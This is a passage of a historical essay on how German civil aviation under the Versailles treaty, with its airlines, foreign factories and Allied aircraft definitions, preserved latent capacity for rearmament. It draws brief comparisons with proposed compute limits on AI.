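# German Civil Aviation and Chemical Industry as a Hidden Base for Rearmament, 1919–1939, and What It Implies for Limits on AI

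## What did the Versailles treaty forbid, and what did it leave?

The disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles, which Germany and the Allied powers signed on 28 June 1919, abolished the German air force and outlawed German poison gas. They did not abolish German civil flying, and they left German companies free to make dyes, medicines and fertiliser. For the next fourteen years these civilian industries preserved skills and factories that Adolf Hitler's government drew on when it began to rearm on a large scale in 1933. It is harder to settle how much they mattered compared with money, trained officers and the inaction of other governments. The case is relevant to proposals to limit advanced artificial intelligence because many of them would restrict the most dangerous systems while commercial AI continued to grow.

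### The bans

The treaty took effect on 10 January 1920. Its disarmament terms are in Part V, Articles 159 to 213. Article 160 capped the army at 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers, and limited it to keeping order at home and guarding the frontiers. It also dissolved the General Staff, which had planned Germany's wars. The navy could keep 15,000 men. Germans called these reduced armed forces, which lasted until 1935, the Reichswehr.

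The treaty required privates to enlist for twelve years and new officers to serve for twenty-five. Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, trace how the Allies arrived at these terms. A committee under the French Marshal Ferdinand Foch had first proposed 200,000 conscripts serving one year each. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, objected that Germany would then have two million trained men within ten years. Foch answered that such men would be "soldiers of a sort", and that an army's quality lay in its cadres, the permanent core of leaders and instructors around whom a larger force can form. He said a small standing army would supply that core. Lloyd George won on long service, and Foch then got the total cut to 100,000. Burns and Urquidi think both men were making political arguments in military language,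 and they are probably right, but Foch's warning was still a good one. The treaty left Germany with a small army of long-serving professionals who could later lead and train a larger one.

Six articles matter most for aviation and chemistry:

| Article | What it required of Germany | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 168 | Make arms and munitions only in factories that the Allies had approved, and close all other arms works | Three months for the closures |
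| 171 | Neither make nor import poison gas, nor materials "specially intended" for it | None |
| 172 | Tell the Allies how it had made its wartime explosives and toxic substances | Three months |
| 198 | Have no military or naval air force | None, apart from a brief allowance of 100 unarmed seaplanes to search for mines |
| 201 | Neither make nor import aircraft, aircraft engines or parts of either | The ban itself lasted only six months |
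| 202 | Hand over all military and naval aircraft and their equipment | Three months |

Article 202 covered aeroplanes and airships as well as engines, bomb-dropping gear, cameras, wireless sets, airship sheds and the plants that made hydrogen for the airships. Other articles tried to prevent indirect rearmament. Article 177 forbade universities, shooting clubs and touring clubs to concern themselves with military matters, and Article 179 obliged Germany to stop its citizens from leaving to join or train foreign air forces. These articles dealt thoroughly with the military aviation Germany already had, but not with the civil aviation it might develop later.

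### The gap

In chemistry, the gap was the word "specially" in Article 171. A line that fills shells with gas has only one purpose, but a chlorine plant has several. Chlorine was the gas the German army released at Ypres in 1915, and it is also a raw material for bleaches and dyes. Synthetic nitrogen, meaning ammonia made from air and hydrogen, is used in both fertiliser and explosives. A plant that made either product for the civilian market was not "specially intended" for war, whatever it had made in 1917.

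Article 172 gave the Allies a description of Germany's wartime processes, but the German chemists who had developed them still knew how they worked. Article 168 could have reached further, since a strict reader might have counted the dye works among the places that had made "war material", but the Allies left the large dye and nitrogen plants standing.

The Allies left the gap in aviation deliberately. An Allied commission under the French general Maurice Duval brought draft air terms to the Supreme War Council, the Allies' joint decision-making body, on 6 March 1919. According to Burns and Urquidi, the delegates agreed that commercial and military aviation were different, but also that Germany could easily convert commercial aircraft to military use. The French and Italians, and less firmly the British and Japanese, concluded that the Allies would have to control German commercial aircraft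 even after the peace. The Americans wanted to restrict only military aviation.

Robert Lansing, the American secretary of state, compared aircraft to horses, which can draw a gun or a plough. He argued that it was better to take away the guns than to deprive Germany of commercially valuable machines. On 17 March Duval reported that the British, Italian, Japanese and French delegates all wanted extended control over German aviation. President Woodrow Wilson replied that trains could carry guns too, and asked whether the Allies should limit the making of trains. Other articles already limited military equipment, and he would go no further. The discussion ended there, and Burns and Urquidi describe his reply as the closest he came to an ultimatum on the military terms. The Associated Press reported that month, in *Aerial Terms for Germans Are Adopted*, that the council had not thought it feasible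 to prohibit commercial aeroplanes.

The comparison with horses rightly shows that a total ban would have affected mail, passengers and freight as well as bombers, but it works less well as a guide to safety. The gun is the difficult part of a horse-drawn gun to make, so an inspector who removes it has removed most of the threat. A bomber is closer to the reverse, because bomb racks and machine guns are fairly simple to add, while a sound airframe, a reliable engine and a trained crew take years to produce. Lansing's remedy left all three in German hands. Wilson's comparison with trains has a similar weakness, because Article 198 was meant to leave Germany with no air power at all, whereas nobody was trying to abolish its railways as a military force.

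The signed treaty followed the American view. Duval's draft had included a ban on airfields near the frontiers, which the delegates accepted once they heard that it covered only military airfields, but the ban does not appear in the final air clauses. A separate part of the treaty, on air navigation, assumed that Germany would have civil aircraft. According to a summary in a New Zealand newspaper, the *Dominion* (1919), headed *Section II—Aerial Navigation*, Germany had to recognise Allied certificates of airworthiness and apply the Allies' air convention to its own aircraft over its own territory until 1923, unless it joined the League of Nations or the convention sooner.

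The Allies took a stricter approach to submarines. Article 191 of the treaty forbade Germany to build or acquire any submarine, "even for commercial purposes", so inspectors did not have to determine what a submarine was for. The ban also sacrificed little trade, because cargo submarines had almost no peacetime market, and nobody at Paris had to defend a German submarine trade as Lansing defended German aviation. Aircraft were as easy to convert to military use as submarines, or nearly as easy, but people could already see a commercial future for them.

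Some Allied officials saw the danger almost at once. One speaker at an Allied council warned that Germany might be creating a "strong offensive force" under cover of subsidised civil aviation, according to minutes the U.S. State Department published as *Paris Peace Conf. 180.03501/52*.

### Dual use, latent capacity and conversion time

Three terms help describe what the treaty left in place. The first, *dual use*, means having both civilian and military applications, as Lansing's horse does.

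*Latent military capacity* is a broader idea that covers the skills, plants, designs and organisations a government could turn into weapons or forces. For example, a mechanic who overhauls engines for an airline is a civilian with no weapon, so he does not count towards any limit in Part V. But an air force would need thousands of people with his skills, and training them from nothing would take a long time. The treaty's drafters were aware of this. Article 8 of the League of Nations Covenant, which forms the first part of the treaty, has League members exchange information about industries "adaptable to war-like purposes". However, it required members only to share information, and Germany was not yet a member.

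*Conversion time* is the time from a decision to rearm until a civilian asset gives usable military service. If a workshop can fit bomb racks to an airliner in two weeks, but the crew needs four months of practice before it can find and hit a target, the conversion time is four months, the longer of the two. Anyone who looks only at the aircraft will estimate two weeks and overrate the danger. They could also underrate it, if they see a harmless airliner and miss that its crew has been practising for years.

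A treaty like this one, which leaves latent capacity in place, can still improve safety if conversion to military use is slow and other governments notice it and use the delay to respond. It helps much less if conversion is fast or nobody acts on the warning.

### Inspectors with a deadline

Articles 203 to 210 set up three Inter-Allied Commissions of Control to check that Germany complied, one each for military, naval and air matters. On paper, their members could go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked. The German government had to give them the documents they asked for, supply labour for the destruction the treaty required, and pay all the commissions' costs. The air commission had to list all aeronautical material in the country, inspect aircraft and engine factories, and visit every aerodrome and shed.

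Article 203 gave the commissions control over only those clauses that carried a time limit. The handover of military aircraft had one, but the bans on poison gas and on an air force, as the table above shows, did not. On a literal reading, inspectors could watch Germany surrender its military aircraft but had no mandate to stay and make sure it built no more.

On 17 March 1919, the same day that Wilson refused to restrict commercial aviation, the council also decided to put an end date on inspection. The French had wanted permanent control. General Tasker Bliss, an American delegate on Foch's committee, replied that the US Senate would probably reject any treaty that kept American occupation troops abroad for good. The Americans also argued that permanent inspection by outsiders was legally incompatible with German sovereignty, which the peace would restore. The British feared that it would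 breed resentment and undermine the settlement. Each objection had some merit, and the Senate did reject the treaty, though not over inspection. Still, the two decisions made each other worse, because an open-ended civilian exemption needs long-term inspection more than a total ban does.

Burns and Urquidi calculate from the treaty's deadlines that the commissions should have finished by 31 March 1920, but Allied inspectors remained in Germany until 1927. For the period after the commissions left, the treaty provided only Article 213, which required Germany to assist any investigation the League's Council approved by majority vote. The French had asked that a complaint from any one signatory oblige the Council to check the facts at once. Under Wilson's compromise, the Council would investigate only if enough of its member governments wanted to.

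Part of the explanation is the Allies' motive for disarming Germany. Burns and Urquidi find that the Allies were at first less concerned with securing a lasting peace than with being able to send their own armies home. Early in 1919 they mostly discussed terms that would lapse with the armistice. Only in February did a quarrel over how to renew the armistice lead them to consider permanent terms. The council settled nearly all of these within five weeks and spent much of that time on conscription and the size of the army.

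### Main dates

- **1919:** Germany signs the Treaty of Versailles on 28 June. It comes into force the following January.
- **1922:** The Allies let Germany build civil aircraft again, within technical limits, the 1922 definitions, above which an aircraft counts as military.
- **1926:** A new agreement with the Allies frees German civil aviation from most of those limits. In the same year Germany founds Luft Hansa, its subsidised national airline.
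- **1927:** The last of the control commissions leaves Germany.
- **1933:** Hitler becomes chancellor in January. His government begins to build an air force, the Luftwaffe, in secret.
- **1935:** In March Germany announces the Luftwaffe and brings back conscription, both in open breach of the treaty.
- **1939:** Germany invades Poland on 1 September, and the Second World War begins in Europe.

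## How did the Allies tell civil aircraft from military ones?

The treaty banned German military aviation without defining a military aircraft. According to Burns and Urquidi, Duval had promised in his draft that the final text would include rules for "a commercial air service in Germany". But the Allies included none that distinguished civil aircraft from military ones. They settled on a test only in April 1922, nearly three years after Germany signed.

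### The Groves letter

On 10 September 1919 Brigadier-General P. R. G. Groves, air adviser to the British delegation in Paris, wrote to London about a German plan for an air mail service. The British foreign secretary, Arthur Balfour, gave the letter to the Allied council the next day, along with his warning of a "strong offensive force". The letter and the plan are in the U.S. State Department's *Notes of a Meeting of the Heads of Delegations* (1919).

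A German company proposed six mail lines out of Cologne. For the first, to Berlin by way of Hanover, it wanted 170 aircraft. It counted two at each of 17 intermediate stations, 15 at each of three main stations, and 48 for the daily flights, then added a third for repairs. The timetable had twelve flights a day in each direction, so the company was asking for seven aircraft per flight. Some reserve made sense because engines failed often in 1919, and the company planned the stations as relays where a fresh aircraft or a car could take over the mail. Groves thought the repair allowance was too small and put the real need at 200 or more. He worried that an airline could justify almost any reserve this way. He expected the six lines together to need several thousand aircraft.

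The company had already bought 140 aircraft, all military types, from the German government, along with 60 spare airframes and 200 engines. It argued that Article 202, which made Germany hand over its military aircraft, did not cover the aircraft it had bought, because they were new and had never flown in the war. It also offered to pay for an Allied officer to check that they were useless for fighting. A captain of the German General Staff signed the proposal.

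Groves judged an aircraft by its type, whether or not it had been to war. The Gotha was the twin-engined bomber that had raided London in 1917. Groves held that one built after the armistice without bomb racks was "nevertheless, a Gotha", and that Germany could adapt it for war within 24 hours. That estimate was probably close to accurate in 1919, because Germany still had plenty of wartime crews to fly the aircraft, but it would become less realistic each year as those men aged and forgot their training.

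Groves believed that "the military brain of Germany" meant to build air power "under camouflage of civil aviation", and that the Allies could not prevent it because the Supreme Council had refused the measures its aeronautical advisers had recommended. He did not list those measures, but they were most likely the lasting controls over German aviation that Wilson had rejected in March as a restriction on ordinary commerce. Groves thought the Allies could still delay the scheme if they enforced the air clauses to the letter and strongly supported General Masterman, the British head of the air control commission. The council asked Allied experts for a report.

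### The air control commission and the longer ban

Masterman's commission did not apply Groves's test strictly. It released some wartime aircraft for civil use, marked them with stamps and a star, and required Germany to surrender or destroy the rest. Vocke's history of German civil aircraft registration, *Zulassung und Kennzeichnung der deutschen Zivilflugzeuge 1914-1934* (1981), prints the commission's list for 31 March 1921. The list has 135 aircraft for the whole country, fewer than the mail company had wanted for a single route, and 122 of them were former military machines.

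Some German firms cheated by cutting the stamps and stars out of crashed aircraft and building them into better aircraft of the same type. They also replaced the serial numbers on engines with false ones. When inspectors came, the approved aircraft stood in front of the hangar while newer ones sat next door. The commission found spare engines behind false walls and in disguised cellars. According to Vocke, some people hid aircraft out of national pride, but many discharged pilots had no other trade, and the airlines could not keep worn-out machines flying on the few spare parts the commission allowed. An inspector who found a hidden engine could not tell from the engine why it had been hidden.

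Owners could not rely on the commission's approval either. In August 1920 it released four wartime biplanes to Balug, a small airline in Baden, but in February 1921 it ordered them destroyed, partly because Balug's aircraft had crossed neutral and occupied territory. An airline with a base at Lörrach, on the Swiss border, could hardly avoid doing so. The commission later complained of a "mock funeral ceremony" for the aircraft, with speeches abusing the Allies. Balug soon went into liquidation.

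The treaty's six-month ban on building aircraft should have ended on 10 July 1920. The Allies decided at Boulogne to extend it, saying Germany had not finished surrendering its military aircraft. The German government replied that the treaty gave the Allies no right to do so. After the Allies threatened in May 1921 to occupy the whole Ruhr, Germany's main industrial district, Germany accepted the longer ban, agreed to pay 25 million marks for aircraft it had exported illegally, and promised to recognise whatever definition of a military aircraft the Allies later chose. A German law of 29 June 1921 then indefinitely banned building or importing aircraft and engines. An ordinance in July seized every aircraft that German firms had built since January 1920.

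In February 1922 the commission counted 190 aircraft that firms had built or were building in breach of the ban. About 100 of them were Junkers F 13s, small all-metal airliners. The makers answered that the commission had publicly approved these types as civil, and that they had taken the approval to cover newly built aircraft. As a compromise, the two sides agreed that the Allies would take a quarter of the aircraft and Germany would hold the rest until the ban ended. By then many of the F 13s were out of reach in the United States, Colombia, the Netherlands and Danzig, a free city outside Germany where the import ban did not apply.

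After the 1921 law, Junkers turned to making motorboats, suitcases, cupboards and cutlery from duralumin, the aluminium alloy it used for aircraft. Albatros made furniture. Vocke explains that the firms did this to keep a core of skilled workers employed. The ban therefore stopped most aircraft production in Germany without breaking up the workforces needed to restart it.

### The 1922 definitions

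The Allies declared the surrender of military aircraft complete on 5 February 1922. On 14 April they issued the definitions, and on 5 May the building ban ended. From then on the test was mainly performance. Laurent Eynac, the French under-secretary for air, described nine rules in a statement summarised in Papers Past's *German Air Traffic*, a New Zealand newspaper report of July 1922:

| Subject | Rule |
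|---|---|
| Pilotless flight | Any aircraft able to fly without a pilot is military |
| Fittings | Any aircraft that can take military equipment is military |
| Ceiling | No higher than 4,000 metres |
| Speed | No more than 170 km/h, apparently measured at 2,000 metres |
| Fuel | No more than a set maximum |
| Load | No more than 600 kg |
| Airships | No more than 30,000 cubic metres if rigid, 25,000 if semi-rigid, 20,000 if non-rigid |
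| Registers | Germany must declare its aviation factories and register all aircraft, pilots and pupil pilots |
| Stocks | No more spare engines and parts than civil aircraft strictly need |

The rules also limited engine power, though Eynac's summary does not mention it. The Paris newspaper *Le Matin* had listed power among the agreed limits in March, according to the Evening Post's *German Aircraft* (1922), and Hansard (1923) records that Sir Samuel Hoare, the British air minister, included it when he described the rules to Parliament. The limit is usually given as 60 horsepower for a single-seater, which would have ruled out any useful fighter. Larger aircraft do not seem to have faced such a simple cap, since the Allies later approved a Junkers design with one 450-horsepower engine.

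The choice of limits makes military sense because fighters need speed and altitude, while bombers need load and fuel capacity. Inspectors could also apply numerical limits without judging what an owner intended, which is part of the appeal of a compute threshold, a legal limit on AI models trained with more than a stated amount of compute. But airlines wanted the same qualities in their aircraft as air forces did. Every improvement that made airliners more profitable also brought them closer to the limits, so the limits were bound to become more restrictive as civil aviation advanced.

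The Allies did not apply these numbers to themselves. Hoare told Parliament that a British aircraft entering Germany counted as civil if it was "designed for commercial use only, and not of a military type". Groves had used much the same test in 1919.

The Committee of Guarantee, a smaller body led by the British Group Captain Arthur Burdett, replaced the air control commission in May 1922. German firms now had to send the committee a description of each new aircraft type before building it. The committee checked the design against the definitions and visited the factories. Firms often submitted several versions of an aircraft and decided later which to build. The visits gave the Allies a good view of German design, and Vocke finds it astonishing how little they did with what they learned.

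Part of the reason may be that nobody felt responsible for the long term. In December 1920, British officials discussed what should happen once the air control commission closed. A Foreign Office minute, in History Commons' *Inter-Allied Aeronautical Commission of Control* (1920), called investigations under Article 213 a matter for the League "in which neither we nor the Air Ministry are concerned".

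### Two airliners against the limits

The Staaken E 4/20 was the most advanced airliner destroyed under the definitions. Adolf Rohrbach designed it for the Zeppelin works at Staaken, near Berlin, which finished it in September 1920. It was all metal, with four engines and room for 12 to 18 passengers. Its top speed was over 200 km/h, at least 30 km/h above the limit, and Vocke notes that the best fighters of 1920 were hardly faster. It would also have exceeded the load limit, since twelve passengers at 75 kg each weigh 900 kg. The Allies had it scrapped in November 1922. Their case was reasonable, because an aircraft that could carry a ton at the speed of a fighter would have made an excellent bomber.

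A converted AEG biplane shows the opposite difficulty. AEG had designed it for ground attack, and after the war airlines used it to carry passengers and mail. The aviation history site flyingmachines.ru lists a top speed of 150 km/h and a useful load of 520 kg, both within the limits, but a ceiling of about 4,500 metres, which is above the limit. Yet four survived to join Luft Hansa's fleet in 1926. Perhaps the published ceiling is for a lightly loaded aircraft and the committee measured the ceiling with a full load. If so, whether the aircraft counted as civil or military depended on how much it carried during the test.

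On 18 December 1922, eight months after the definitions appeared, the transport ministry in Berlin was still holding a meeting on how to interpret them. The Junkers engineer Zindel (1922) recorded it in *Niederschrift von Zindel (Jfa) über die Besprechung im Reichsverkehrsministerium am 18.12.22*. The Allies also applied the limits to aircraft they had already released. In November 1922 they ordered the destruction of several wartime machines used for transport and aerial survey, which by then had little military value. The owners of two Fokker fighters saved them by flying them to Lithuania first.

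### More from less power

German manufacturers protested that the rules made flying dangerous. Felix Kasinger, director of their association, told the *Daily Telegraph*'s air correspondent that an airliner should be able to cruise on two-thirds of its power and keep the other third for bad weather (reprinted in *German Aircraft*, Papers Past).

Some simple physics shows what this meant. At a given height, the power an aircraft needs rises roughly with its drag and with the cube of its speed. Top speed therefore follows

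$$v \propto \left(\frac{P}{D}\right)^{1/3}$$

where *P* is engine power and *D* stands for how much drag the shape produces. An aircraft that reaches 170 km/h at full power will cruise at about 148 km/h on two-thirds of it. So the definitions did not forbid a safe reserve of power, but they made the airline pay for it in speed. Kasinger had a commercial grievance more than a safety one. He also conceded that no sharp line yet existed between military and civil aircraft, which was exactly what the Allies feared.

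The same relation explains why designers worked on drag and weight. An aircraft with half the drag needs only half the power for the same speed, and a lighter structure lets a small engine carry more passengers. The definitions rewarded this work and probably reinforced a style that German designers already had. Later writers often credit the definitions with pushing those designers towards clean, efficient aircraft, but the best examples, the Junkers F 13 of 1919 and the Rohrbach E 4/20 of 1920, were finished before anyone had written a limit.

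Efficient airframes also made the limits easier to evade, because a good airframe can take a bigger engine. In 1924 Junkers developed the G 24, a three-engine airliner. It exceeded the limits, so the company applied for approval of a weaker aircraft, the "G 23", in several versions. One had a 185-horsepower Junkers engine in the nose and two 100-horsepower engines on the wings, 385 horsepower in all. Tests showed that only the version with three of the Junkers engines, 555 horsepower, could fly profitably for an airline. A committee that approved the weaker version had in effect approved all of the stronger one except its engines. By the cube-root rule, the stronger version's extra power adds about 13 per cent to the top speed, enough to raise it from 160 km/h to 181.

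The full-power G 24 could not carry German markings in German airline service, so it flew with Swiss and Swedish ones. In 1925 a Zurich airline and a Junkers branch in Malmö appeared as the owners of aircraft that flew German routes, still under the name G 23. According to Vocke, the arrangement nearly failed that September, when regional airlines in the Junkers group publicly christened the "Swedish" aircraft with names such as *Dresden*. The transport ministry, fearing trouble with the Allies, sharply reprimanded Junkers, and *Dresden* became *Diana*. The following April, a policeman in Hanover who had to report a minor fault on one of these aircraft, which had "Luft Hansa" painted on its nose, wrote that it belonged directly to Luft Hansa and indirectly to Sweden.

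Dornier used Italy in much the same way. Its Wal flying boat was too powerful to count as civil under the Allied definitions, so Dornier built it near Pisa from 1923. In 1925 a German airline flew four Wals between Danzig and Stockholm with Italian markings. The German government had offered firms financial incentives to move production abroad, and Junkers, Rohrbach, Heinkel and Albatros all had foreign works or partners. Eynac admitted in 1922 that German construction in other countries was a "delicate point". The Allies had no commission to inspect factories in Malmö or Pisa, as they could in Dessau.

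### The airspace dispute

Germany's position in the middle of Europe gave it leverage. A direct air line from Paris to Warsaw or Prague, the capitals of France's eastern allies, had to cross German territory. The treaty gave Allied aircraft free passage over Germany and the right to land there, but the general right lasted only until 1 January 1923. Six months before that date, the *Daily Telegraph*'s correspondent saw that Germany could retaliate for the definitions by keeping foreign airlines out. It would not need a formal ban, because it could refuse them airfields and signals.

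Article 200 of the treaty also let Allied aircraft cross Germany until the last occupation troops had left. The British government evidently did not think this was enough for its airlines. In May 1923 Hoare told Parliament that British civil flights into unoccupied Germany rested on a "temporary and provisional arrangement". He wanted a proper agreement but could not yet sign one, because the Allies' 1919 air convention barred members from making such agreements with non-members such as Germany. Members had drafted an amendment, but not all had ratified it.

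So the Allies could limit what Germany built, and Germany could limit where Allied airlines flew. Germany's leverage grew as air travel spread. Closed German airspace was a nuisance to a few small companies in 1922, but by 1925 airlines were planning networks across the continent. Germany kept this leverage under the Anglo-German agreement of June 1927, published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1928). The agreement let each country's aircraft fly over the other, but a regular airline route needed special permission from both governments.

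### The Paris agreement of May 1926

In June 1925 the Allies confirmed the definitions in a slightly looser form. By then the G 24, the Wal and a new Dornier airliner all exceeded the limits, which Vocke calls almost ridiculous. Less than a year later the Allies gave up the definitions. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom signed the new agreement on 7 May 1926, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol constituting an Agreement for the application of Article 198* (1926). As the title indicates, the signatories presented it as applying the ban on a German air force, not relaxing it.

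The agreement removed the limits on the performance of civil aircraft and ended the Allies' say over which types Germany could register. It kept the ban on military aviation and on making or importing warplanes. The German government then issued its own rules. *German Holds Control of Air*, an American newspaper report apparently from 1926 and held by Utah Digital Newspapers, lists them. Aircraft could not have armour or mountings for weapons, pilots could not receive military instruction, and every aircraft factory needed a licence from the ministry responsible for transport.

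This returned the Allies to asking whether an aircraft carried military equipment, a test Groves had dismissed in 1919 because a workshop could add the equipment in a day. It also gave supervision of German aviation to the German transport ministry's aviation department, headed by Ernst Brandenburg, who had led Gotha raids on London in 1917. Brandenburg had the confidence of the Reichswehr, which Vocke says promoted civil aviation in many ways until 1932.

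Germany signed so that its airlines could fly their best aircraft openly and its factories could build them at home. To explain why the Allies signed, Vocke points to better relations after the Locarno treaties of 1925, in which Germany accepted its western borders, and to Brandenburg's skill as a negotiator. Access to German airspace was probably part of the bargain too. On 26 May, within days of the agreement taking effect, Luft Hansa opened a service from Berlin to Paris with the former *Dresden*, now in German markings.

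The limits the Allies gave up had also become hard to defend. Eynac had warned in 1922 that Germany could soon build between 5,000 and 20,000 commercial aircraft. Vocke estimates new registrations from the highest number issued each year, and these came to only about 50 in both 1921 and 1922, 175 in 1924 and 310 in 1925. The 1925 figure is somewhat inflated because an air race that year had its own block of numbers. Registrations did not surge after the limits ended, staying between 177 and 262 a year from 1926 to 1932. The small market and the lack of money kept the fleet down whether or not the definitions were in force.

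At first, the Allies achieved the delay Groves had asked for. In September 1921 Germany had 108 aircraft licensed for air transport, far fewer than the thousands he had feared, and the large, fast machines that would have made the best bombers had been scrapped by the end of 1922. The building ban and the seizures achieved most of this. The definitions contributed less, and by 1925 their main effect on the G 24 was to change its registration letters.

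But the delay came early, when Germany had neither the money nor a government ready to use a converted air fleet, and by 1933 the aircraft of 1920 would have been obsolete. The ability to design and build new ones could still matter by then. The Allies had slowed that work in Germany without stopping it, and after May 1926 they no longer had the right to approve a German design before a firm built it.

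## What did the airline and the aircraft firms keep in being?

German aircraft and engine makers employed about 125,000 people in 1918, according to *Adler und Kranich* (Budrass 2016), a history of the national airline. The military history site Weapons and Warfare puts the figure at barely more than 4,000 at the end of January 1933. About 97 per cent of the jobs had gone, but civil aviation preserved a few design offices with workshops attached, some research, a large network of airfields, and an airline whose staff had years of practice at flying to a timetable.

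Most of the collapse came between 1920 and 1922, under the building ban. AEG and Siemens closed their aircraft departments. Early in 1922 the German chancellor, Joseph Wirth, wrote to Masterman of the air control commission that only eight significant firms were left. Wirth wanted the Allies to lift the ban, so he had reason to make the industry's condition sound bad.

Budrass thinks the ban also unintentionally helped German aviation. Many of the firms that gave up had relied on wartime designs. When Junkers, Dornier and Rohrbach, which were developing metal transport aircraft, returned to the market in 1922, they no longer faced their old competitors. Airlines in the Allied countries, meanwhile, were still flying surplus warplanes that were expensive to run.

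### Paying for an airline that lost money

German airlines ran at a loss from the start. In the early 1920s their income covered just over a quarter of their costs, and Budrass finds that Luft Hansa never came close to covering its costs before it stopped flying in 1945. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Early Years of German Commercial Aviation* calls the airline "hugely profitable", but it also reports a government subsidy of 18 million marks a year. Budrass's account is more believable because he worked in the company's archive.

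The government began paying airlines by the kilometre in 1920. After the currency reform of 1924 the rate was two Reichsmarks, and that year's route subsidies came to just under 4.7 million. By comparison, the government paid out more than 580 million for economic damage from the occupation of the Ruhr. Until 1926 only the Communists objected to the air subsidies in parliament.

The subsidy conditions mattered more than the amount. Airlines had to use aircraft, engines and instruments made by German firms from German materials, unless an import would bring in new technology. They could employ only German citizens. From 1924 they could not fly former military types on subsidised routes, so they had to buy new aircraft. They also had to train one pilot for every 20,000 subsidised kilometres. The transport ministry published its first set of conditions in April 1921 and marked the later ones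 confidential.

In effect, the ministry was using the airlines to place orders with the manufacturers. Budrass concludes that air transport had to serve the aircraft industry, and that this made it harder to build a profitable airline. Deutscher Aero Lloyd, then one of the two big airlines, had 60 aircraft after a 1923 merger but needed only the 21 most modern for its scheduled routes.

Cities paid for most of the airfields. The national government held back from building airports because of the treaty, so town councils built them. An airport did not guarantee flights, so the councils began to subsidise airlines as well, and the airlines played them off against one another. In Westphalia, for example, the city of Dortmund and two regional authorities put up more than 70 per cent of the capital for a local air company. By 1926 Germany had 18,500 kilometres of air routes, compared with 12,400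 in France, 10,100 in the United States and 2,100 in Britain.

Each stop on these routes needed a landing ground, fuel and mechanics, and the national government helped pay for radio and weather services. An air force could use all of this with little change. But the councils had chosen the sites for civic reasons, and until 1926 the Allies allowed no German commercial airfields in the occupied Rhineland. The network was therefore weakest in the area closest to France.

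### Luft Hansa

By 1923 two airline groups were left. Shipping companies, manufacturers and banks owned Deutscher Aero Lloyd, and the aircraft maker Hugo Junkers owned the other group. *Power and Initiative in Twentieth Century Germany* (Byers, 2002), a study based on the Junkers archive, describes how Junkers lost his airline. In September 1925 he could no longer cover his costs and asked the government for help. The transport ministry and the Reichswehr used the crisis to merge his airline with its rival, and the ministry's trustees ran his factories for eleven months. The merged company, Deutsche Luft Hansa, was founded on 6 January 1926 and began flying in April with 162 aircraft.

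The idea came from Ernst Brandenburg, the former bomber commander who ran the ministry's aviation department. Budrass, in the newspaper junge Welt (2026), describes it as a policy of clean hands. Germany would move money from illegal air rearmament into civil flying as a sign of good faith, and the Allies might then negotiate over the ban on an air force.

The Reichswehr did not want to lose the money, but Brandenburg won its reluctant consent by arguing in private that Luft Hansa's orders would give the aircraft firms practice in series production, even if they never made a weapon. In series production, a factory builds many copies of one design with the same tools and interchangeable parts. It can expand by adding machines and workers, so it can grow much faster than a workshop that fits each aircraft together by hand.

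Brandenburg's reasoning was sound, but the orders were too small to test it. The 162 aircraft that Luft Hansa inherited came in 18 models, an average of nine each. Germany registered at most an estimated 262 new aircraft a year, so manufacturers could learn to build in batches but not to mass-produce.

The airline probably did more to preserve management skill. Erhard Milch, who sat on its board from 1926, had joined Junkers with a group of wartime flyers. At Luft Hansa he helped run a large fleet with its repair shops and ground staff, and he was a customer of every important manufacturer. When he became Göring's deputy at the new air ministry in 1933, he already knew from this work which firms could deliver what they promised.

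Milch also brought political connections. When the government looked for savings in 1929, Luft Hansa was the republic's largest recipient of subsidies. According to Budrass in junge Welt, its directors fought cuts by threatening to side with the Nazis. Milch regularly took Göring to the best restaurant in Berlin, and the airline lent Hitler an aircraft. They did this more or less in public, so that ministers would notice.

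Luft Hansa's crews kept up some skills that pilots could not learn on short flights in good weather. In 1926 the airline opened a night service from Berlin to Königsberg in East Prussia. At night or in cloud a pilot cannot see the horizon, so he needs instruments to keep the wings level and lights or radio signals to find his way. Bomber crews need the same training and equipment.

Radio navigation shows how close civil and military uses were. In the early 1930s the Berlin firm C. Lorenz developed a landing aid that sent out two overlapping radio beams, one carrying dots and the other dashes. On the centre line the pilot heard a steady tone. A pilot who drifted to one side heard dots or dashes and steered back towards the line. The Luftwaffe later used a more powerful version to guide bombers to targets in Britain.

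### The manufacturers and their foreign plants

Five firms did much of the important design work:

| Firm | Base in Germany | Works or partners abroad | Position at the end of 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junkers | Dessau | Fili, near Moscow; Limhamn, near Malmö in Sweden | Insolvent, but still the largest manufacturer |
| Heinkel | Warnemünde | Svenska Aero, near Stockholm | Working, partly on secret Reichswehr orders |
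| Dornier | Friedrichshafen | Marina di Pisa in Italy; Altenrhein in Switzerland | Working, with a new bomber in flight tests |
| Rohrbach | Berlin | Copenhagen | Short of orders |
| Bayerische Flugzeugwerke (BFW), with Willy Messerschmitt as designer | Augsburg | None | Recovering from bankruptcy |

The firms could build warplanes in their foreign plants, as well as airliners that exceeded the 1922 limits. Budrass finds that Junkers, Dornier and Heinkel set up their foreign branches on their own initiative and that the Reichswehr then attached its projects to them. At Limhamn, Junkers built a bomber version of its G 24 airliner and a two-seat fighter, the K 47. This work kept some designers familiar with gun mountings, bomb loads and the stresses of combat manoeuvres, which they could not learn from building airliners.

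Budrass argues that as long as the Reichswehr could use the foreign plants and train flyers in the Soviet Union, it did not depend on German airlines to take on military tasks.

The firms were fragile at home. After crashes of Messerschmitt's M 20 airliner, Luft Hansa cancelled an order for more, which helped push BFW into bankruptcy in 1931. Junkers got his factories back in September 1926 but had to stay out of German airlines. By 1929 weak sales and expensive engine research had used up his cash. In November 1932 he sold the company that made his gas water heaters, his last steady source of income.

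Byers argues that officials saw Junkers as an obstacle, so they refused him aid and used his insolvency to push him out of his own company. The design team at Dessau stayed after he left. Bankruptcy therefore did not necessarily destroy military capacity, and it could make a firm easier for the state to control.

Engines were the industry's weakest point. The three-engined Ju 52 airliner of 1932 used American-designed engines that BMW built under licence. Messerschmitt's first Bf 109 fighter first flew in 1935 with a British Rolls-Royce engine because the German engine planned for it was not ready.

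### The failure at Fili

The most ambitious of the foreign plants was at Fili, outside Moscow. Junkers wanted a factory beyond the reach of Allied inspectors and a foothold for an airline across Russia. The Reichswehr wanted warplanes and an understanding with the Soviet government against Poland, and the Soviets wanted German technology.

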